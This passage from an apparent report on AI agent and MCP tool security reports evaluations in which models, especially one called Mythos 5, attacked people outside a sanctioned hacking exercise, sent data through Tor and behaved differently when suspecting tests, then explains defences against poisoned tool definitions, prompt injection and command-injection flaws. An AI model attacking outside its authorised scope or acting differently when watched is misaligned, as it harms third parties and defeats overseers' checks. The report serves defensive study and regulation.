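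Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers also asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. With about four additions, it usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. The model could reach the right conclusion from its context when asked, but did not act on it during the task.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack. With this and all 16 other additions, it attacked in three of 25 samples (12%). For this model, a direct prohibition had a much larger effect than information about the person it would harm. That fits Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.7 responded to clues about authorisation, although the two experiments used different models and edits.

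A prohibition that fails in 12% of samples is not a dependable safeguard for an agent with open internet access. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's request, not in a summary. The model might follow them more reliably there, but the experiment did not test this.

### Permission and opportunity

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether other models would do the same. Each challenge specified a target the model could attack and began with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

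| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low scores have different causes. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 did not attack, their written reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or outside the task. The reasoning of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly described practical obstacles, as did that of Mythos 5 when it failed to attack. In one run, Mythos 5 could not create a GitHub account because it could not pass a test meant to keep out automated programs.

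A model that stops only because it lacks an account may attack once someone gives it one. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore weak evidence about how it would behave with an email tool or a logged-in browser.

The simulation makes some results hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were made up, so it may behave differently when it believes the results are real. The newer Claude models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Their low rates could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of its runs.

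### From individual cases to rates

A single well-documented incident can show that a failure is possible and which tools and permissions it required, but not how often it happens. Even reports that give totals can yield very different rates. In July, Anthropic found intrusions in six of the 141,006 runs it searched, or about one in 23,500. In the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and in the simulated challenges it attempted an attack in 60%.

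These figures are compatible because they cover different models and situations. The large search included any run in which Claude might have had internet access. The UK test combined a hard task with a connection that was certainly open, and the simulated challenges started from a point where the model had already failed. None of the three is an estimate for ordinary use, where people seldom ask an agent to break into a computer and the usual safeguards are on.

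Incident counts also depend on who looks for incidents and what they can detect. The UK institute noticed its incident because one agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. But automated filters selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, so the result depends on how well the filters and Claude detected intrusions.

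The total number of uses is also unknown for tools outside test systems. Koi could count malicious skills on ClawHub and downloads of `postmark-mcp`, but not the agents that ran these tools or the harmless calls agents made with other tools over the same period.

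## Defences and rules: what has been tested and who is responsible

The incidents had different causes, so a defence that would have stopped one may do nothing against another. Some defences check the tool's definition, and others limit its permissions, restrict how the agent plans, or look for signs that a definition has misled the model.

### Fingerprints and signatures

MCP leaves it to the host to notice that a definition has changed since the user approved it. Instead of comparing the full texts, the host can compare fingerprints, or hashes, computed from them. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and any edit almost certainly gives a different one. If D₀ is the approved definition and D is the one the server has just sent, the host pauses the tool and asks the user again when

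H(D) ≠ H(D₀)

where H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. D has to include the whole argument schema, because the model also reads the explanations of the arguments. The host should also put the fields in a fixed order first, or it will ask again when a server only rearranges them.

The table shows what happens after three changes to the calendar tool.

| Change | Fingerprint | What the host does |
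|---|---|---|
| The company adds `attendees` and the sentence about invitations | Different | Shows the new text and asks the user |
| A new owner adds an instruction to read a private file | Different | Shows the new text and asks the user |
| The company makes the program copy every event to a second address | Same | Runs the tool as before |

The host doesn't detect the copying because the fingerprint covers only the text that the server sends. It would have missed the malicious update to `postmark-mcp` for the same reason. If the server runs on the user's machine, the host can also fingerprint the package and refuse to install updates without approval. It can't do this for a remote server, whose program runs on the company's computers.

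A digital signature shows who published a definition. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) catalogue 38 threats to MCP systems in *MCP-38* and point out that the protocol does not require any check of a server's identity or the integrity of its content. They recommend signed tool definitions, among other measures. A signature stops an impostor from altering a definition if the host knows the publisher's real key. It does not protect against a publisher who turns malicious, and someone who buys the calendar company will probably get its keys too.

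The main drawback of these checks is repeated approval, because rewording a description is one of the most common changes developers make. Companies can check centrally so that employees don't have to. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, describes Microsoft guidance that recommends keeping copies of approved definitions in a registry. A changed tool then raises an alert, but someone still has to judge whether the new text is safe.

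### Permissions and MCP's authorization rules

If the calendar program's credentials only allow it to read events, a new version cannot create any, even if its definition or code has been changed to do so. Narrow permissions are less useful when an attack needs the same access as the tool's proper work. `postmark-mcp` needed permission to send email, and that permission also let it send a copy to its developer.

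MCP had no authorization rules when it launched. According to Dhamsania, the maintainers added them in March 2025 and have tightened them several times since. They use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an agent connects to a protected calendar server as follows:

1. The client contacts the server without a login. The server refuses, tells the client how to find the login service and should name the permissions it needs, such as `events:read`.
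2. The client sends the user to the login service and specifies which MCP server it wants to use.
3. The user approves, and the login service returns a code. If the reply names the service that issued it, the client must check that this is the service it contacted.
4. The client exchanges the code for a token, which it attaches to every request.
5. The calendar server must check that the token is meant for it. It must not accept tokens for other services or pass them on.

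The check in step 3, mandatory since July 2026, protects against attacks that make a client confuse one login service with another. The Model Context Protocol project considers such attacks more common with MCP because one client often connects to many servers. The client proceeds without the check if a login service neither names itself nor advertises that it will. The rule in step 5 prevents a malicious server from using its token to enter the user's other accounts. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) security requirements, tying tokens to one server works only if the login service supports it.

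If the agent later calls `create_event`, the server can reply that the call requires `events:write`. The client then requests a new token that combines the old permissions with the new one. This saves the user from approving the same permissions twice, but an agent's permissions tend to accumulate as it works.

Authorization is still optional under the July revision of the Model Context Protocol, although SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reported that the revision "mandates OAuth 2.1". Local servers that communicate with the client directly should take their credentials from the machine's settings. The rules also do not cover whether a tool's definition accurately describes what the tool does.

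### Isolation and confirmation

A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. It can stop a tool from sending stolen data to an unknown address even if the tool's code has changed. But it may also block access the agent needs, and it has to work as intended. Anthropic and Irregular believed that their cybersecurity tests had no internet connection.

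Confirmation requires a person to approve the model's tool call before it runs. Shen and colleagues list consent fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to repeated requests, as a separate threat. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users approved them without reading. But a person who approves nearly every request can easily miss a rare harmful one.

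Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is a reasonable way to supervise code edits, which a programmer can undo, but it does not help once the agent has made a payment or sent an email.

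Isolation can make confirmation more useful by reducing how often users are asked to approve an action. In Anthropic's internal use, a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% because the agent could act freely within set limits. A host can then reserve confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse or sessions that break Meta's Rule of Two. But confirmation cannot catch a hidden change to a tool's program, such as the one in `postmark-mcp`.

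### Planning before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, does not rely on the model to recognise an attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the meeting date in Tom's latest email and add the meeting to the calendar. One model, which sees the request but not the email, writes a short program:

```python
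email = get_latest_email(sender="Tom")
date = extract_date(email)
create_event(title="Meeting with Tom", start=date, duration_minutes=60)
```

A second model reads the email and returns the date. It has no tools, so it cannot carry out an instruction in the email to forward the user's inbox. Separate software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks every call against security policies. A policy might forbid sending a private document to an address that came from an email.

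On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with prompt injections, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The loss is modest, but the design suits some tasks much better than others. For example, if the user asks the agent to do whatever Tom's email requests, the first model cannot write the plan without knowing what the email says. An attacker who controls the email can still supply a false date. The design also requires someone to write the security policies.

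CaMeL treats tool definitions as trusted because the planning model has to read them, which leaves a gap when tools can change. A later paper, *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives a worked example in which a poisoned tool description makes the planning model write the attacker's email address directly into the program. CaMeL labels any value written in the program as coming from the user, so the call passes a policy that recipients must come from the user. The paper does not measure how often this attack succeeds, but the example suggests that a host using CaMeL should let the planning model see only definitions that someone has approved.

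### MindGuard

MindGuard, the system that Wang and colleagues built, looks for poisoned definitions inside the model. When a language model produces a token, it gives different weights, called attention, to different parts of its context. If the user asks to create a folder and the model instead calls a tool that reads a private file, the description of some third tool may have received unusually high attention. MindGuard compares the influence of each tool that the model did not call with the influence of the request and the called tool:

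α = w(uncalled tool) / (w(user's request) + w(called tool))

MindGuard first filters out tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. Each w is then the sum of the squared attention weights between that part of the context and the tool call. MindGuard computes α separately for the choice of tool and for the arguments, because a poisoned definition may change only one argument, such as an email's recipient. If α exceeds a threshold, MindGuard flags the call and identifies the uncalled tool as the source.

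Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on cases from MCPTox and on ordinary tool calls from another dataset. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B without reasoning.

| Threshold | Poisoned calls caught | False alarms with a poisoned tool present | False alarms with only clean tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

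Only 68 of this model's calls were poisoned, and the strictest setting missed six of them. Average precision, which summarises the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, ranged from 94.4% to 99.4% across the seven model settings tested when the harmless examples contained only clean tools. It ranged from 81.6% to 98.1% when they also contained poisoned tools that the model had ignored.

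Even a low rate of false alarms can be a burden when attacks are rare. With reasoning on, MindGuard's strictest setting caught 87.4% of poisoned calls and wrongly flagged 0.4% of clean ones. If ten calls in 100,000 were poisoned, it would catch about nine and raise about 400 false alarms. Some false alarms could come from legitimate tool descriptions that refer to other tools, such as the note in MCPEvol-Bench that a second tool can look up station codes.

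MindGuard adds less than a second per call and needs no extra model calls, but it needs access to the model's attention, which only the model's provider or someone running an open model has. Wang and colleagues tested only open models with up to about 14 billion parameters. They also left out calls to the poisoned tool itself because they assumed ordinary permission checks would block those calls. They argue that an attacker would struggle to influence a model without attracting its attention, but they offer no guarantee.

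### SpellSmith

SpellSmith deals with security flaws in tools that are not malicious. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 reported vulnerabilities in MCP servers. In 43 of them, the program passed input to a sensitive operation without proper checks. For example, one tool for converting web pages to text could be made to fetch pages from inside a private network. Developers took 37 days on average to fix a flaw, and four of their 41 fixes did not work.

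SpellSmith rewrites a tool's description without changing its program. It infers from the tool's name, description and schema which arguments could be dangerous, then adds a warning and instructions on what the model should refuse. Before a call, it also prompts the model to reconsider whether the call is safe and fits the user's request. Shi and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o with 792 malicious prompts. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

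| Warning in the description | Without reconsidering | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| SpellSmith's warning | 6.69% | 0.04% |

A warning about the wrong flaw worked nearly as well as SpellSmith's own, so much of the benefit may come from making the model more cautious in general. Asking the model to reconsider did more than any warning. An agent that refused everything would score zero in this table, and Shi and colleagues report no test on harmless requests, so the model may also have refused work it should have done.

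The method also assumes that the server is honest, so it would not reveal a malicious program. Anyone who can call the tool without going through the model can still exploit the flaw. A host that adds such warnings has to fingerprint the server's original text as well as its own version, or it may keep showing the model an old description after the tool has changed.

### The dispute over local servers

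Developers disagree about who should provide such protection. In April 2026, the security company OX Security published a report on how MCP starts local servers. The host runs a command stored in the user's settings, such as one that launches the calendar program. If an attacker can change the settings, the host will run the attacker's command instead, even if that command doesn't start a working MCP server.

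*The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, from OX Security, calls this a critical design flaw in Anthropic's official software kits. OX Security's researchers ran commands on six live platforms and got a harmless test entry into nine of eleven MCP registries. In the code editor Windsurf, the attack needed no click from the user. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, explains that the editor's AI proposed a change to the settings file, and Windsurf applied it and ran the command immediately.

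OX's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is much less certain than these demonstrations. Its figure of more than 150 million downloads is a poor measure of exposure, because a copy of the software is at risk only if an outsider can influence the command. OX also sells products that detect this problem.

According to OX Security, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and said that developers are responsible for checking the input. bdtechtalks reports that Microsoft and LangChain, which makes software for building agents, took a similar position, arguing that a universal protocol should not restrict what developers can run. The Model Context Protocol project's general security policy states that a malicious local server can already run any code, because the user has started it.

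That policy is right about a malicious server, but many of OX's cases involve an outsider who supplies the command through a web form or a prompt injection. The application developers who allowed this made a serious mistake. The maintainers could still make that mistake less likely by setting a safer default in the official kits, which would reach many developers who never read the security advice. Only three of the ten products in OX's list had a fix when OX published it.

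OX proposes that the kits run only commands from an approved list or a declared manifest. In one of OX's own examples, the agent software Upsonic had such a list, but an attacker could get around it by passing arguments to permitted programs such as `npx`, which downloads and runs other packages.

### Who enforces the July 2026 rules

The July revision led to a similar argument. Gal Meiri of Akamai, which sells security services, wrote that the revision leaves critical security boundaries "entirely up to the developers". Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, agrees that enforcement has moved from the protocol to companies' own systems and developers. Kale's main example is that a prompt injection could plant or read the handle that replaces a session.

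Gateways, which companies use to filter traffic to their servers, are another example. Each request to a remote server now repeats the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway can route it without reading the whole message. An attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and `delete_event` in the message itself. The specification requires servers to reject such a mismatch, but a gateway that relies on the header is safe only if the server behind it follows this rule.

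The revision also removed some old weaknesses. For example, a server can now send the user a question only while it is processing a request. SecurityWeek concludes that servers built on the protocol can be attacked in more places, although the protocol itself is not becoming more vulnerable. These warnings describe possible attacks, and several come from Akamai. The protocol already relied on developers before July, for example to obtain users' consent.

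The Model Context Protocol project has groups working on trust labels for tools and on interceptors, which are components that can check messages as an agent runs. The project considers vendors responsible for step-by-step security guides for individual products.

### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU AI Act has no separate rules for agents, but several of its duties can apply when an agent's tools change. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against attack. These duties do not extend to the operators of the tools an agent uses, such as a calendar server. They began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026.

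Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the European Commission's voluntary code of practice, which includes the provision on additional tools, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and must find another way to show that it does.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, deal more directly with changes. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that its provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. Giving a recruitment agent a tool for searching applicants' social media might meet this definition, but clarifying a date format almost certainly would not. A customer who makes such a modification can take on the provider's legal duties.

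The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools, so that it gets the information it needs to comply. Suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, and this exemption probably covers many public MCP servers. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

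### Rules and guidance in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and has no general power to regulate companies. US federal agencies must follow its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which requires them to analyse the security effects of a change to a system before making it. This works well for software that an agency installs itself. If a remote server changes a tool's description, the agency can analyse the change first only if its software detects it and blocks the new version in the meantime.

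NIST's work on agents is guidance or still in preparation. In 2025 it published lessons from a workshop on tool use, including ways to classify tools by their function and access. In early 2026 it asked for evidence on agent security, launched an agent standards initiative, and proposed a project on how agents identify themselves and receive permissions. None of this requires a company to retest an agent when its tools change.

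The National Security Agency published guidance on MCP in May 2026. According to Kale, the agency warned that adoption had outpaced the protocol's security model. Dhamsania reports that the agency and Microsoft both recommend using a shared layer in front of all the servers to check identity and permissions and to keep records.
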